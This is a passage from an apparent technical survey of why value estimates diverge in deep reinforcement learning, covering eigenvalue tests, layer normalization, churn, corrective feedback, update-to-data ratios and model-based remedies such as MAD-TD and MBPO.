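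*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the kernel to work out when a critic diverges. Let $X$ be the stored state-action pairs, and let $X^*$ be the pairs that appear in the targets, each consisting of a next state and the policy's action there. Let $u$ be the list of Bellman residuals, one per stored transition. $G(X,X)$ is the table of kernel values among the stored pairs, and $G(X^*,X)$ is the table between the target pairs and the stored ones.

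One small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the estimates at the stored pairs by $-\eta\,G(X,X)\,u$ and those at the target pairs by $-\eta\,G(X^*,X)\,u$. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the second change from the first gives the change in the residuals, so

$$u_{\text{new}} = (I + \eta A)\,u, \qquad A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $u$ unchanged. The term $-G(X,X)$ is ordinary learning, in which the estimate moves towards its target and the residual shrinks. The term $\gamma\,G(X^*,X)$ is the movement of the target during the same step.

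With a single transition, $A$ is one number. If it is positive, an update moves the target further than the estimate, which is self-excitation. With many transitions, $A$ is a matrix, because an update for one transition also changes the residuals of the others. An eigenvalue of $A$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches one pattern of residuals. Yue and colleagues prove that the residuals diverge exactly when some eigenvalue has a positive real part, because each update then enlarges the corresponding pattern. They use the largest eigenvalue as a warning sign of divergence.

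In the one-state example with the actor frozen at 1,

$$A = 2\gamma - 1 = 0.8.$$

A critic step of 0.1 multiplies the residual by $1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 1.08$, which matches the 8 per cent growth found earlier. For an actor at action $a$, the test gives $A = 1.8a - 1$, which changes sign at $a = 0.556$. The test also reproduces the slower growth of the critic with a trainable constant. Its gradients are $(1,1)$ at the stored action and $(2,1)$ at action 1, so $A = 0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$ and the growth is 7 per cent. Because $A$ does not depend on rewards, they influence where a divergence starts and which way it goes, but not whether the critic can sustain one.

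### Why the actor comes to rest at the border

The proof assumes that, after some point in training, the kernel keeps its proportions and the policy's actions stop changing, so it covers divergence only once the policy has settled. Yue and colleagues did not derive this assumption from anything more basic, but they observed both parts of it after an initial period of offline training on D4RL tasks with a three-layer critic. When the values diverged, the actions moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there.

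The kernel provides a possible explanation. The critics in these experiments consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. When its inputs are large, such a network behaves almost like a linear function, and its gradients grow with the size of the input, as they do for $2\theta a$. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel for a two-layer network with two inputs. An update at the point $(0.1, 0.2)$ changed the output at the distant point $(4, 4)$ about 4.5 times as much as at the point itself. Most simulated robots accept only actions between $-1$ and 1, so the ratio at the edge of a real action range may well be smaller. Even so, when training raises the estimates at stored actions, the scores of extreme actions clearly rise most, and the policy moves towards them.

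The policy then stops at the limit of the action range, where the kernel is largest. After the actor starts the divergence by moving to this limit, the critic sustains it alone. In Hausknecht and Stone's football agent, the outputs had no effective limit, so the actor kept moving.

### A breakdown predicted a hundred steps ahead

Yue and colleagues first tested the eigenvalue as an indicator by training critics with different discount factors, since a larger $\gamma$ strengthens the positive term in $A$. The runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones in which the estimates eventually passed a million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue became large and positive, and then both rose together.

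A more demanding test concerned the form of the growth. The one-state critic grows exponentially because its kernel never changes. In a network, the kernel grows with the weights. If every weight in a two-layer network doubles, both the output and the kernel become about four times as large (ignoring the constant terms in each layer). The percentage growth per step is then proportional to the error itself, and an error that grows in this way reaches infinity after a finite number of steps. Its size follows

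$$\lVert u_t \rVert \propto \frac{1}{1 - ct}$$

for some constant $c$, so the inverse of the error falls in a straight line and training breaks down when the line reaches zero.

Yue and colleagues trained a two-layer critic with plain gradient descent and fitted a line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500. The fitted line, $0.87 - 0.00144\,t$, predicted a breakdown at step 605. On that line, the error at step 500 was still only about 7. When they continued training, the critic's outputs and weights became invalid numbers at the predicted step.

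This is strong evidence for the form of the growth but weaker evidence for the kernel calculation, because the constant $c$ came from the fitted line, not the measured kernel. The growth is different with Adam, the optimizer that DDPG and its descendants normally use. Adam's steps are roughly the same length however large the gradient is, so the weights grow at a steady rate, and the estimates of a critic with $L$ layers grow in proportion to $t^L$. In the D4RL tasks, a three-layer critic's estimates did grow with the cube of time. An agent trained with Adam can therefore produce absurd values for a long time without any sudden breakdown.

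### Layer normalization

If values grow because updates at stored actions also change the values of extreme ones, weakening this effect should stop the growth without restraining the actor. Layer normalization weakens this effect by rescaling the signals inside each layer, so a large input no longer produces large internal signals. When the two-input network used layer normalization, the kernel was highest at the updated point and fell with distance.

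Yue and colleagues compared several such modifications on the walker2d-medium-expert dataset, using TD3 without a slow target network. Layer normalization kept the largest eigenvalue low and the values stable. Weight normalization, which separates the length of each unit's weights from their direction, also reduced the eigenvalue. Weight decay and dropout made little difference. With batch normalization, the eigenvalue started low but rose later, and the value estimates oscillated. A penalty for leaving the data also lowered the eigenvalue, but only by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

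They then tested whether more stable values led to better policies. From each of nine D4RL locomotion datasets they kept a random 1 per cent of the transitions. In a complete trajectory, the next state of one transition is the stored state of the following one, so training directly corrects the value estimates there. A random 1 per cent sample leaves out most of these following transitions, so most next-state estimates get no direct correction. All the standard offline algorithms they tried had diverging values and scored about 50 to 150 in total over the nine tasks, where matching an expert on every task would score 900. Adding layer normalization to the critic raised CQL's total from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228.

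Without layer normalization, CQL failed when data were this scarce, even though it penalizes actions outside the data. But a total score of 300 is only 33 per task, so layer normalization prevented a collapse without making up for the missing data. On the complete datasets, it changed the scores very little, presumably because the critics were already stable.

An experiment on AntMaze compares restraining the actor with changing the critic. It uses Diffusion-QL, an offline method that penalizes the actor for straying from the recorded actions. In one of the large mazes, a weak penalty gave a decent score at first, but then the values diverged and the score dropped to zero. With a strong penalty, the ant never reached the goal because the recorded behaviour was too poor to imitate. The weak penalty worked once layer normalization was added to the critic. The average score late in training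 was 65.4, compared with 1.6 for the original method.

Layer normalization changes more than the link between stored and extreme actions, so better task scores alone do not confirm the explanation. IQL is a useful comparison because its targets contain no untried actions, whereas those of TD3+BC can. In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested both algorithms on the same nine locomotion tasks with 10,000 transitions each. Layer normalization doubled TD3+BC's average score from about 30 to 60 but left IQL's at roughly 47. This difference would be expected if layer normalization works mainly by limiting the growth of the critic's values for untried actions. But it also raised IQL's score by 23 and 28 points on two tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen, so it must have other benefits too.

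### Adam, slow targets and online training

Yue and colleagues state two main limits to their theory. It leaves out slow target networks, which nearly every practical algorithm uses, and it does not cover online training, because new transitions keep changing the kernel. They ran one online experiment, with SAC on two simulated robots. Without a target network, SAC scored close to zero. Adding layer normalization raised its score to that of ordinary SAC, which uses a target network. Layer normalization can therefore replace a target network in these tasks, but the experiment does not test the eigenvalue theory online.

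Qiao and colleagues extend the theory in both directions, starting with the optimizer. Adam moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, so the next residuals depend on the last two sets of residuals and not just the last one. For small steps, however, the condition for stability is almost the same as before. The residuals shrink if every eigenvalue of

$$S = \gamma\,K(X^*,X) - K(X,X)$$

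has a negative real part, where $K$ is the kernel with each weight's contribution rescaled by Adam's step for that weight. When TD3+BC collapsed on human demonstrations of the pen task, the largest real part reached the order of $10^{16}$.

AdamO is an optimizer meant to keep these eigenvalues down. It adds a correction to each of Adam's steps that moves the critic's weight matrices closer to orthogonal ones, which rotate a signal without stretching it. A cap limits how far the correction can work against the critic's ordinary training. On the pen demonstrations, AdamO raised TD3+BC's score from $-4.1$ to 83.1. Qiao and colleagues used a correction 10,000 times stronger on tasks prone to collapse than on some others, so the method relies on knowing which tasks are unstable. AdamO also raised IQL's average on the locomotion tasks from 47.3 to 53.6. At least that part of the benefit doesn't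 depend on the actor, since IQL's targets never include the actor's choices.

For target networks, Qiao and colleagues reason that a copy which moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the critic takes up only that fraction of each update. They therefore weaken the positive term:

$$S_\alpha = \alpha\gamma\,K(X^*,X) - K(X,X).$$

They report that this version matched the observed boundary between convergence and divergence much better. But it assumes that the copy moves by $\alpha$ times the critic's latest step, when the copy actually moves by $\alpha$ times the whole gap between itself and the critic, including any gap left by earlier updates. The two amounts agree if training is already settling down, but they can differ greatly if it is diverging.

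A negative result from the weakened test does not guarantee stability, as the one-state example shows. With plain gradient steps, the actor frozen at 1 and $\alpha = 0.005$, a common setting in TD3, the test gives $0.005 \times 1.8 - 1 = -0.991$, but the critic still diverges. The ratio of its weight to the copy's settles at about 1.7, and because the copy keeps moving toward the critic, both weights grow by 0.37 per cent per update. They double roughly every 190 updates, compared with every nine without a target network. The boundary between stability and divergence stays at action 0.556 for any positive $\alpha$, so in this example a slow target network slows divergence without preventing it.

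The extension to online TD3 and SAC is only an outline, and it requires further conditions. The mix of transitions in the buffer must be almost constant, and the actor and target networks must change much more slowly than the critic. In TD3, the critic that gives the lower score at a given action must also continue to do so. Under these conditions, the eigenvalue test applies to the average course of training. Random batches keep disturbing the residuals, so even a stable critic keeps fluctuating within a small range of error instead of converging exactly.

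Qiao and colleagues say that they saw this pattern late in the online training of TD3 and SAC, but their benchmark results are all offline. The conditions also remove most of what makes online training different. They require that the actor hardly change and that new experience hardly alter the data, which rules out the agent trying an overrated action and getting a worse result than the critic predicted. The outline may describe a critic late in a long run, when the buffer is full and the policy has settled, but it does not establish whether an online agent would reach that state with inflated values.

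### Churn

The kernel is also at work in training that never diverges, because every update changes the outputs at inputs outside the batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study these side effects under the name of churn. For a state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$ that were not in the batch, they define the value churn and the policy churn as

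$$c_Q = Q_{\text{new}}(\bar s,\bar a) - Q_{\text{old}}(\bar s,\bar a), \qquad c_\pi = \pi_{\text{new}}(\bar s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(\bar s).$$

Churn can be considerable. Tang and Berseth cite Schaul and colleagues, who found that a single ordinary update to one deep Q-learning agent changed its preferred action in about 10 per cent of the states in the replay buffer.

To a first approximation, value churn is the kernel multiplied by the error that the update was correcting, so self-excitation is an extreme case of churn. In the one-state example with the actor frozen at 1, the first update raises the estimate at the stored action by 0.09, and the churn at action 1 is 0.18.

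In actor-critic training the two kinds of churn affect each other. Value churn alters the critic's slope at states outside the batch, so the actor's next step there goes in a different direction. Policy churn alters the actions at such states, and with them the scores that enter the critic's targets. Both alter the next updates, which then cause more churn. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. It acts on $Q(s,\pi(s))$, the critic's score of the actor's choice, from two sides:

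$$\begin{aligned} Q_{\text{new}}(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s)) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,\pi_{\text{old}}(s)) ={}& \big[Q_{\text{new}}(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s)) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s))\big] \\ &+ \big[Q_{\text{old}}(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s)) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,\pi_{\text{old}}(s))\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The first bracket comes from the change in the critic and the second from the change in the actor. This score appears in both the critic's targets and the actor's objective, so a distortion from either change affects the training of both networks.

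The chain effect is broader than the loop that inflates values, because its definition does not require the changes to push values upwards. Tang and Berseth argue that the changes can amplify each other but do not derive conditions under which they must. In experiments with TD3 and SAC on simulated robots, they compared each network with its own earlier versions, up to 50 updates back. Both kinds of churn built up over successive updates and then levelled off. The value churn fluctuated above and below zero, with no steady upward direction. The policy churn did tend upwards, in that the changed actions generally had higher values under the critic. This could mean that an improvement learned in one state carried over to others, or that the actor was drifting towards the critic's errors.

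Tang and Berseth found no upward trend in value churn, but this is weak evidence against self-excitation because they measured churn at stored state-action pairs. Self-excitation depends on how much the critic's scores rise at the actions the actor chooses. Measuring churn at $(s,\pi(s))$, with the actor held fixed, would have been more informative.

### Reducing churn, and what the gains show

To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth draw a second random batch at each update and penalize changes in the network's outputs on that batch. They can apply the penalty to the critic, the actor or both. In TD3 and SAC, reducing policy churn often raised returns, most clearly on the four-legged ant task. Reducing value churn helped only slightly, and reducing both did not easily raise returns further. Tang and Berseth suggest that policy churn matters more because the policy acts directly in the environment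 and the target critic already dampens value churn.

Smaller training steps would also reduce churn, but they did not have the same benefit. When Tang and Berseth halved TD3's learning rates, its average return fell from 4,059 to 2,775 on the walker and from 3,069 to 2,409 on the ant.

Reducing value churn helped only modestly in these tasks, which suggests that spillover inside the critic wasn't the main obstacle. Ordinary online TD3 and SAC, with their paired critics and slowly updated target networks, may rarely come close to the runaway value growth seen offline. The modest gain isn't strong evidence of this, though, because the penalty restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

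Gains from lower churn are also hard to attribute to the feedback loop, because IQL improved too and has no such loop. On six AntMaze datasets, reducing policy churn raised IQL's average score from 57 to 62, and reducing value churn raised it to 61. Each version improved five of the six scores, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. As Tang and Berseth point out, IQL lacks the loop because it computes the critic's targets without using the actor. Their penalty also helped PPO, whose actor does not follow a critic's gradient. A better return in TD3 after a reduction in churn therefore does not alone show that the loop had been holding TD3 back. Showing that would also require measuring overestimation at the actor's chosen actions before and after the change.

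A further experiment with IQL suggests that a changing critic can sometimes help the actor. IQL normally trains the actor and the critic side by side. Tang and Berseth instead trained the critic for a million steps, froze it, and then trained the actor against it for another million. Scores were worse on five of the six datasets, and in one large maze the score fell from 42 to 17.5. Neither version contains a feedback loop, so the difference must come from how the actor learns. The critic's final errors may be to blame. A frozen critic keeps the same errors for a million steps, so the actor has more time to exploit them than when the critic is changing. Tang and Berseth guess instead that the finished critic carries the accumulated effects of earlier churn. Whatever the reason, freezing the critic to test for the feedback loop would also change how the actor learns.

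### A bounded version without an actor

A similar cycle can occur in deep Q-learning, which has no actor. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that begins with a positive reward. The network processes the game screen in shared layers and has a separate output for each action. Suppose the agent moves left, receives a reward and sees a nearly identical screen. Training raises the score for moving left on the first screen and, because the network represents the two screens similarly, on the second screen too. The next target uses the highest score on the second screen, which is now more likely to be the score for moving left. This raises the target, and training toward it raises the original score again.

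They looked for this in the Atari game Alien, which has 18 possible actions. In batches of 32 transitions, they counted how often the best-scoring next action matched the stored one. If the two were unrelated and all actions equally likely, there would be about two matches per batch, but the counts were persistently higher. Some of these matches are probably correct choices rather than signs of a trap, because a player going down a corridor often has good reason to keep going in the same direction.

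If the agent replays a single transition over and over and the next score always rises to match the stored one, the update becomes

$$Q_{k+1} = r + \gamma Q_k,$$

which converges to $r/(1-\gamma)$. This growth is bounded, unlike that of the one-state critic, but the bound is not necessarily harmless. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is 100, and if the agent can collect the reward only once, the true value could be as low as 1.

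One cycle is bounded and the other is not because the kernel gives them different ratios between the rise in the next score and the rise in the stored one. Chen and colleagues assume a ratio of 1, and since $\gamma \times 1$ is below 1, the target rises by less than the estimate. In the one-state example with the actor at action 1, the ratio is 2 and the target rises by more than the estimate. For a single transition, the boundary is a ratio of $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the next score rose by 2 per cent more than the stored one at every update, the growth would no longer have a limit.

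## When new experience corrects the critic

An online agent can correct its critic's overestimates in a way that an offline agent can't, because it tries the overrated actions and stores the disappointing results. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this corrective feedback in *DisCor*. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that overestimates may even help an agent that learns from its own current actions, because they lead it to explore unfamiliar ones. Corrective feedback works better against overestimates than underestimates. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) point out in *Stealing That Free Lunch* that a policy avoids the actions its critic underrates, so the agent rarely collects the data that would raise their scores.

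The safeguard works only if the agent tries the action in the state where the critic overrates it, training samples the result often enough, and the correction lowers the critic's estimate faster than bootstrapping raises it. Online training guarantees none of these. In the earlier cart-pole example, the critic's targets include the estimated value of a hard push at fifteen degrees, but the agent never tries that push because it no longer lets the pole tip that far.

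### The one-state example with new data

Suppose the actor in the one-state example has reached action 1, and the agent now tries it and stores the reward of $-1$. The critic's estimate for this transition is $2\theta$ and its target is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2\theta$. The estimate changes by 2 for each unit of $\theta$, so the transition pushes the weight by $2(-1 - 0.2\theta) = -2 - 0.4\theta$. The old transition, with action 0.5, still pushes it by $0.1 + 0.8\theta$. If a share $p$ of each batch is the new transition, the average push is

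$$(1-p)(0.1 + 0.8\theta) + p(-2 - 0.4\theta) = (0.1 - 2.1p) + (0.8 - 1.2p)\,\theta.$$

The weight falls when this is negative. At $p = 1/2$ the push is $-0.95 + 0.2\theta$, so the correction works only if $\theta$ is below 4.75. Above that, the weight grows without limit, even though half of every batch is evidence that action 1 is harmful. When $p \ge 2/3$, the second bracket is zero or negative, and the correction works however large the weight is.

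The share needed depends on how long the error has been growing. The table uses the weights from the original example, in which the actor was free to move and the agent had not yet tried action 1.

| Updates before the first try | Weight $\theta$ | Share of new data needed to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.30 | 31% |
| 20 | 4.4 | 49% |
| 50 | 45.4 | 64% |
| 100 | 2,135 | 67% |

In a real buffer, the share of new data starts near zero and rises as the agent acts. Suppose the buffer holds ten copies of the old transition when the weight $\theta$ is 1.30, each step adds one copy of the new transition, and each update averages over the whole buffer. With one update per step, the weight peaks at 1.49 after four steps. After 22 steps it is negative, so the critic's slope reverses and the actor moves away from action 1. With eight updates per step, the weight climbs to 20.9 and takes 33 steps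 to become negative. The agent collects the same data in both cases, but the extra updates let the error grow more before the data change.

A large stock of old data has a similar effect. With 1,000 old transitions and one update per step, the weight would reach about $10^{22}$ before the correction took effect. Few real critics are as fragile as the one in this example, which has a single weight and no target network.

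The correction is slow partly because one try reveals little of the error. After five rounds, the target from the new transition is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2.60 = 1.34$, which still includes the inflated score of 2.60. The Bellman residual, the gap between that score and the target, is therefore only 1.26, while the whole error is 12.6.

### Two agents, one stream of data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens without corrective feedback by training two DDPG agents on the simulated hopper at the same time. Only one agent acted, but both learned from its transitions for a million steps. The passive agent performed much worse than the acting one in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's remained stable.

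Both agents bootstrapped, trained on the same data, and updated their actors along their own critics' gradients. They started from different weights, and only the acting agent chose the actions in the data. If the passive agent's critic overrated a movement that the acting agent had no reason to make, the buffer held no experience to correct the error. The comparison is good evidence that corrective feedback helps keep ordinary DDPG stable on the hopper.

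More varied data did not make up for the missing feedback. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained a passive agent on a million transitions that another DDPG agent had collected with heavy exploration noise, and the passive agent's value estimates were still highly unstable. When they trained a passive agent on a million transitions from an expert, its actor soon moved away from the expert's actions and its value estimates diverged rapidly.

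*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extended the test to Atari games and called it tandem learning. Both agents used double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning with no actor, and trained on identical batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimation grew with training.

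To test the role of bootstrapping, they computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks. The overestimation disappeared, which is consistent with it growing when an agent trains on its own inflated value estimates. But the passive agent's game scores improved only slightly, so runaway values can't fully explain its failure. A small error in the value of a rarely tried action can make that action look best, and the passive agent never collects the experience that would correct its choice.

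Ostrovski and colleagues found the same problem even when the passive agent started with a good policy. They copied a trained agent, froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. It also fell when they trained the copy to predict the frozen policy's observed returns, without bootstrapping. The copy predicted well for the actions that policy usually took but could be badly wrong about others. Because performance can fall without bootstrapping, the diverging values in the hopper experiment are more specific evidence of a feedback loop than the fall in performance is.

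The passive agent then collected some of its own data. The gap shrank substantially when this data made up 10 to 20 per cent of its batches, and disappeared at 50 per cent. Greater variety in the data probably does not explain this on its own, because a larger replay buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline rather than preventing it.

These shares are not directly comparable with $p$ in the one-state example, because $p$ counts only tries of the overrated action, whereas an Atari agent's own data cover many states and actions. The Atari agents also had their own data from the start, before large errors could build up. However, the effect of extra training in the Atari experiments was consistent with the one-state example. The passive agent did worse when Ostrovski and colleagues gave it more updates on the same data.

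### When trying an action does not correct its score

An agent can gather plenty of its own experience without correcting its critic. Kumar and colleagues compared a bandit problem, in which each decision is independent and the reward is the whole target, with a small task that requires bootstrapping. They tracked the critic's error in the states that the current policy visited. The error fell in the bandit problem until training converged after about 25 rounds, but with bootstrapping it rose for long periods in frequently visited states.

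The critic's target for the state visited most often can be wrong because of errors in its estimates for the states visited least often. In a tree with seven states, for example, every episode starts at the root, passes through one of two middle states and ends at one of four leaves, where the agent receives the reward. The agent visits the root in every episode but each leaf in only a quarter of them on average. The root's target depends on the critic's estimates for the middle states, whose targets depend on its estimates for the leaves.

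Updates towards wrong targets would only delay learning in a table, but in a network, such an update at the root can also spoil a correct estimate at a leaf. Kumar and colleagues prove that there are tasks with $2^H$ states in which the number of rounds Q-learning needs grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$, even if the critic can represent the right answer almost perfectly. This bound is exponential in $H$, but its growth rate depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. For $H = 100$, $\gamma^{-H}$ is about 37,600 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and only 2.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

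They also trained neural networks on small tasks in which they could calculate the optimal values exactly. They included every possible transition in the training data, so missing experience could not cause any failure. The critic's error still rose sharply at times, and policies that had been close to optimal got worse. These experiments used Q-learning without an actor, and the error measure counted overestimates and underestimates alike. The results show that new data may not correct a bootstrapped critic, but they don't show that the remaining errors are overestimates.

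Kumar and colleagues' remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. A second network $\Delta$ estimates the error that the critic has accumulated at each state and action. DisCor weights each transition in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')}{\tau}\right),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. In the tree, this shifts training towards the leaves, whose targets are simply rewards, and then back towards the root as the estimates improve.

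On ten robot manipulation tasks learned together, SAC with DisCor had a success rate 50 per cent higher than SAC alone. After 500,000 steps, it had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for SAC. On standard simulated robots, where SAC already did well, the benefit was small. Prioritized replay, which trains more often on transitions with large residuals, performed poorly on the manipulation tasks. A large residual may come from a wrong target, so training on that transition more often can spread the error. These success rates do not show how far DisCor reduced overestimation.

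### Many updates between steps

The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Researchers raise it so that the agent learns more from each step, which matters when steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot. But a higher ratio also lets the actor and critic train each other for more updates before the agent collects new experience.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions, and then resumed ordinary training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. They attributed this to a "primacy bias", in which an agent overfits its early experience and then fails to learn from later experience.

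In a second experiment, a failing agent had collected enough useful experience but could not learn from it. The researchers trained SAC on the same robot with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its buffer to a new agent with fresh weights, that agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the buffer more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step across a set of simulated robot tasks.

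The term primacy bias covers failures with different causes. In one sparse-reward task, an agent reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its stored episodes, but its critic learned nothing useful. In another task, the critic's values diverged and did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps, even though the algorithm used two critics to reduce overestimation. Resets solved both problems, so a successful reset does not indicate which problem an agent had.

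Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment to find out what goes wrong in the critic. They used SAC on a task in which a robot finger spins an object, with five random seeds for each version. The agent collected 1,000 transitions with random actions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally.

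The critic's values started at a reasonable level and then diverged, and more updates led to larger values. The values were inflated even for the stored states and actions. Ordinary overfitting doesn't easily explain this, since a critic that had memorized its early data should have accurate values for those states and actions. Most agents eventually learned, but those with more initial updates took longer to start learning. They had to unlearn the inflated values before they could improve.

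Sometimes the values instead dropped suddenly from very high to very low, and the critic's internal features lost much of their variety. Some of these agents recovered with new data, but others did not. Hussing and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Nikishin and colleagues' agent never recovered.

The researchers suspected that the divergence began when the critic overrated actions outside the data. To test this, they penalized the actor during the initial updates for moving away from the stored actions. The values still diverged, but much less. This supports a role for the feedback loop, because the penalty restricted which actions could enter the critic's targets. The remaining divergence may have another cause, or it may come from the differences that the penalty still allowed between the actor's choices and the stored actions.

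The same problem occurred without an artificial start. Hussing and colleagues trained SAC to make a simulated humanoid run, using 32 updates per step throughout. The values diverged at different times in different runs, not just at the beginning, and the critic's losses became very large. The agent was collecting new experience all along, so corrective feedback was present but too weak to prevent the divergence. They also report that the values diverged in some other tasks even with one update per step, particularly where early rewards were small and uninformative.

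*Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, a large comparison of design choices published in 2026, treats a high update-to-data ratio as a risk mainly in early learning, when the buffer is small. The humanoid runs show that the risk can persist even after the buffer has grown. Hussing and colleagues conjecture that it depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions rather than on the amount of data.

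### The optimizer's part in the divergence

Hussing and colleagues think that the divergence starts with actions the critic overrates and that the Adam optimizer then amplifies it. Adam keeps one running average of recent gradients, which gives each step its direction, and a second of their squares, which rescales the step for each weight. During the initial updates, the second average grew along with the critic's values.

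They replaced Adam during the initial updates to separate the effects of its two averages. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which uses only the first average, almost eliminated the divergence. RMSProp, which uses only the second, led to more divergence than Adam. They concluded that rescaling by the second average was the main problem.

The result fits that explanation, but the optimizers may also differ in how far they move the weights. Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so plain gradient descent may just have needed more updates to diverge. Hussing and colleagues note that critics can learn very slowly without optimizers such as Adam, and Yue and colleagues' earlier experiment showed a critic diverging with plain gradient descent. The optimizer can therefore affect how fast values grow, but removing its rescaling does not guarantee stability.

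Their own remedy changes the critic's last hidden layer. The critic computes a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and multiplies them by a list of weights $w$ to produce its score. *Unit-ball feature normalization* divides the features by their overall length first:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert} \cdot w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w \rVert.$$

An action's features now have a length of 1, however extreme the action is. The action's score can grow only if the final weights grow, not because the earlier layers produce larger signals.

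With normalized features, the agent began learning immediately after 100,000 initial updates on 1,000 transitions, and its value estimates were on the right scale. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, an agent with normalized features and eight updates per step performed as well on average as one with periodic resets and 32 updates per step. On the difficult simulated dog tasks, ordinary SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while SAC with normalized features performed very well with a single update per step.

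These results are evidence against overfitting as the main explanation, since normalization left the old data in the buffer and did not restart the networks. But controlling the critic's values did not solve every problem. Even with normalized features, performance fell slightly when Hussing and colleagues raised the number of updates per step from eight to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the lost performance, so the actor must have had a problem of its own, which their experiments do not explain.

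### Simulated tries of the missing actions

If values diverge because the data lack the actor's current actions, adding those actions should help even if the number of updates stays high. Voelcker and colleagues tested this with MAD-TD, an algorithm their paper introduces. They first showed that a TD3 agent's overestimation on the dog-walking task increased as the update-to-data ratio rose from 1 to 8 to 16. New data prevented complete divergence, but severe overestimation early in training took a long time to fade.

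MAD-TD learns a model that predicts the reward and next state for any action. It replaces 5 per cent of each training batch with predicted transitions. Each starts from a stored state but uses the action the actor would now choose there. In the cart-pole example, MAD-TD would simulate the untried push at fifteen degrees.

The critic's error on the actor's current actions fell to about the same level as its error on held-out stored transitions, and the early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, more updates per step had left performance unchanged or made it worse, but with the simulated transitions they improved it or held it steady.

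In a control experiment, Voelcker and colleagues again replaced 5 per cent of each batch with simulated data, but used random actions instead of the actor's. Performance fell to about the level of the agent without simulated data. The critic needed evidence about the actions the actor preferred, so more data in general was not enough. This is the clearest support for the idea that corrective feedback works by testing those actions.

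In the one-state example, a share of 5 per cent would be far too small to lower the critic's weight. It may have been enough for MAD-TD because the simulated tries began at the start of training, before large errors developed, and because the critic's design already limited its values. Both versions that Voelcker and colleagues compared had this design, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Periodic resets did little to help MAD-TD, and the researchers found no evidence that a primacy bias was harming it.

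Barkley and Fridovich-Keil obtained much less encouraging results with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). This algorithm also adds simulated transitions to SAC's training data, but in much larger amounts, up to 95 per cent of each batch, and it makes 20 updates per step. They found that MBPO learned faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection. However, it did no better than a random policy on six of the 15 tasks they used from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine.

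In the tasks where MBPO failed, its critic often gave values that were far too low, although on the four-legged robot the simulated data increased overestimation. MBPO's model of the environment was inaccurate, and on the hopper tasks its prediction error was larger than the quantities it was predicting. Training on false outcomes does not correct the critic.

They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which gives the true outcome of every action. This greatly reduced the underestimation and let MBPO learn in tasks where it had failed before. But in four of the six tasks they tested, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, so true outcomes for the actor's current actions were not enough. One possible reason is the problem Kumar and colleagues describe, since even when a transition is simulated perfectly, the critic's target includes its own estimate of what follows.

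Part of the failure was specific to MBPO's model. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) found that rewards and changes in state were on very different scales in these tasks, so the model learned the rewards poorly and the critic underestimated values. The way the model represented changes in state also made its predictions too variable. Correcting both problems restored MBPO's performance. The conflict with MAD-TD therefore seems to be more about how accurate simulated tries are and how much of the training data they replace than about whether they can help.

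### Early growth as a warning

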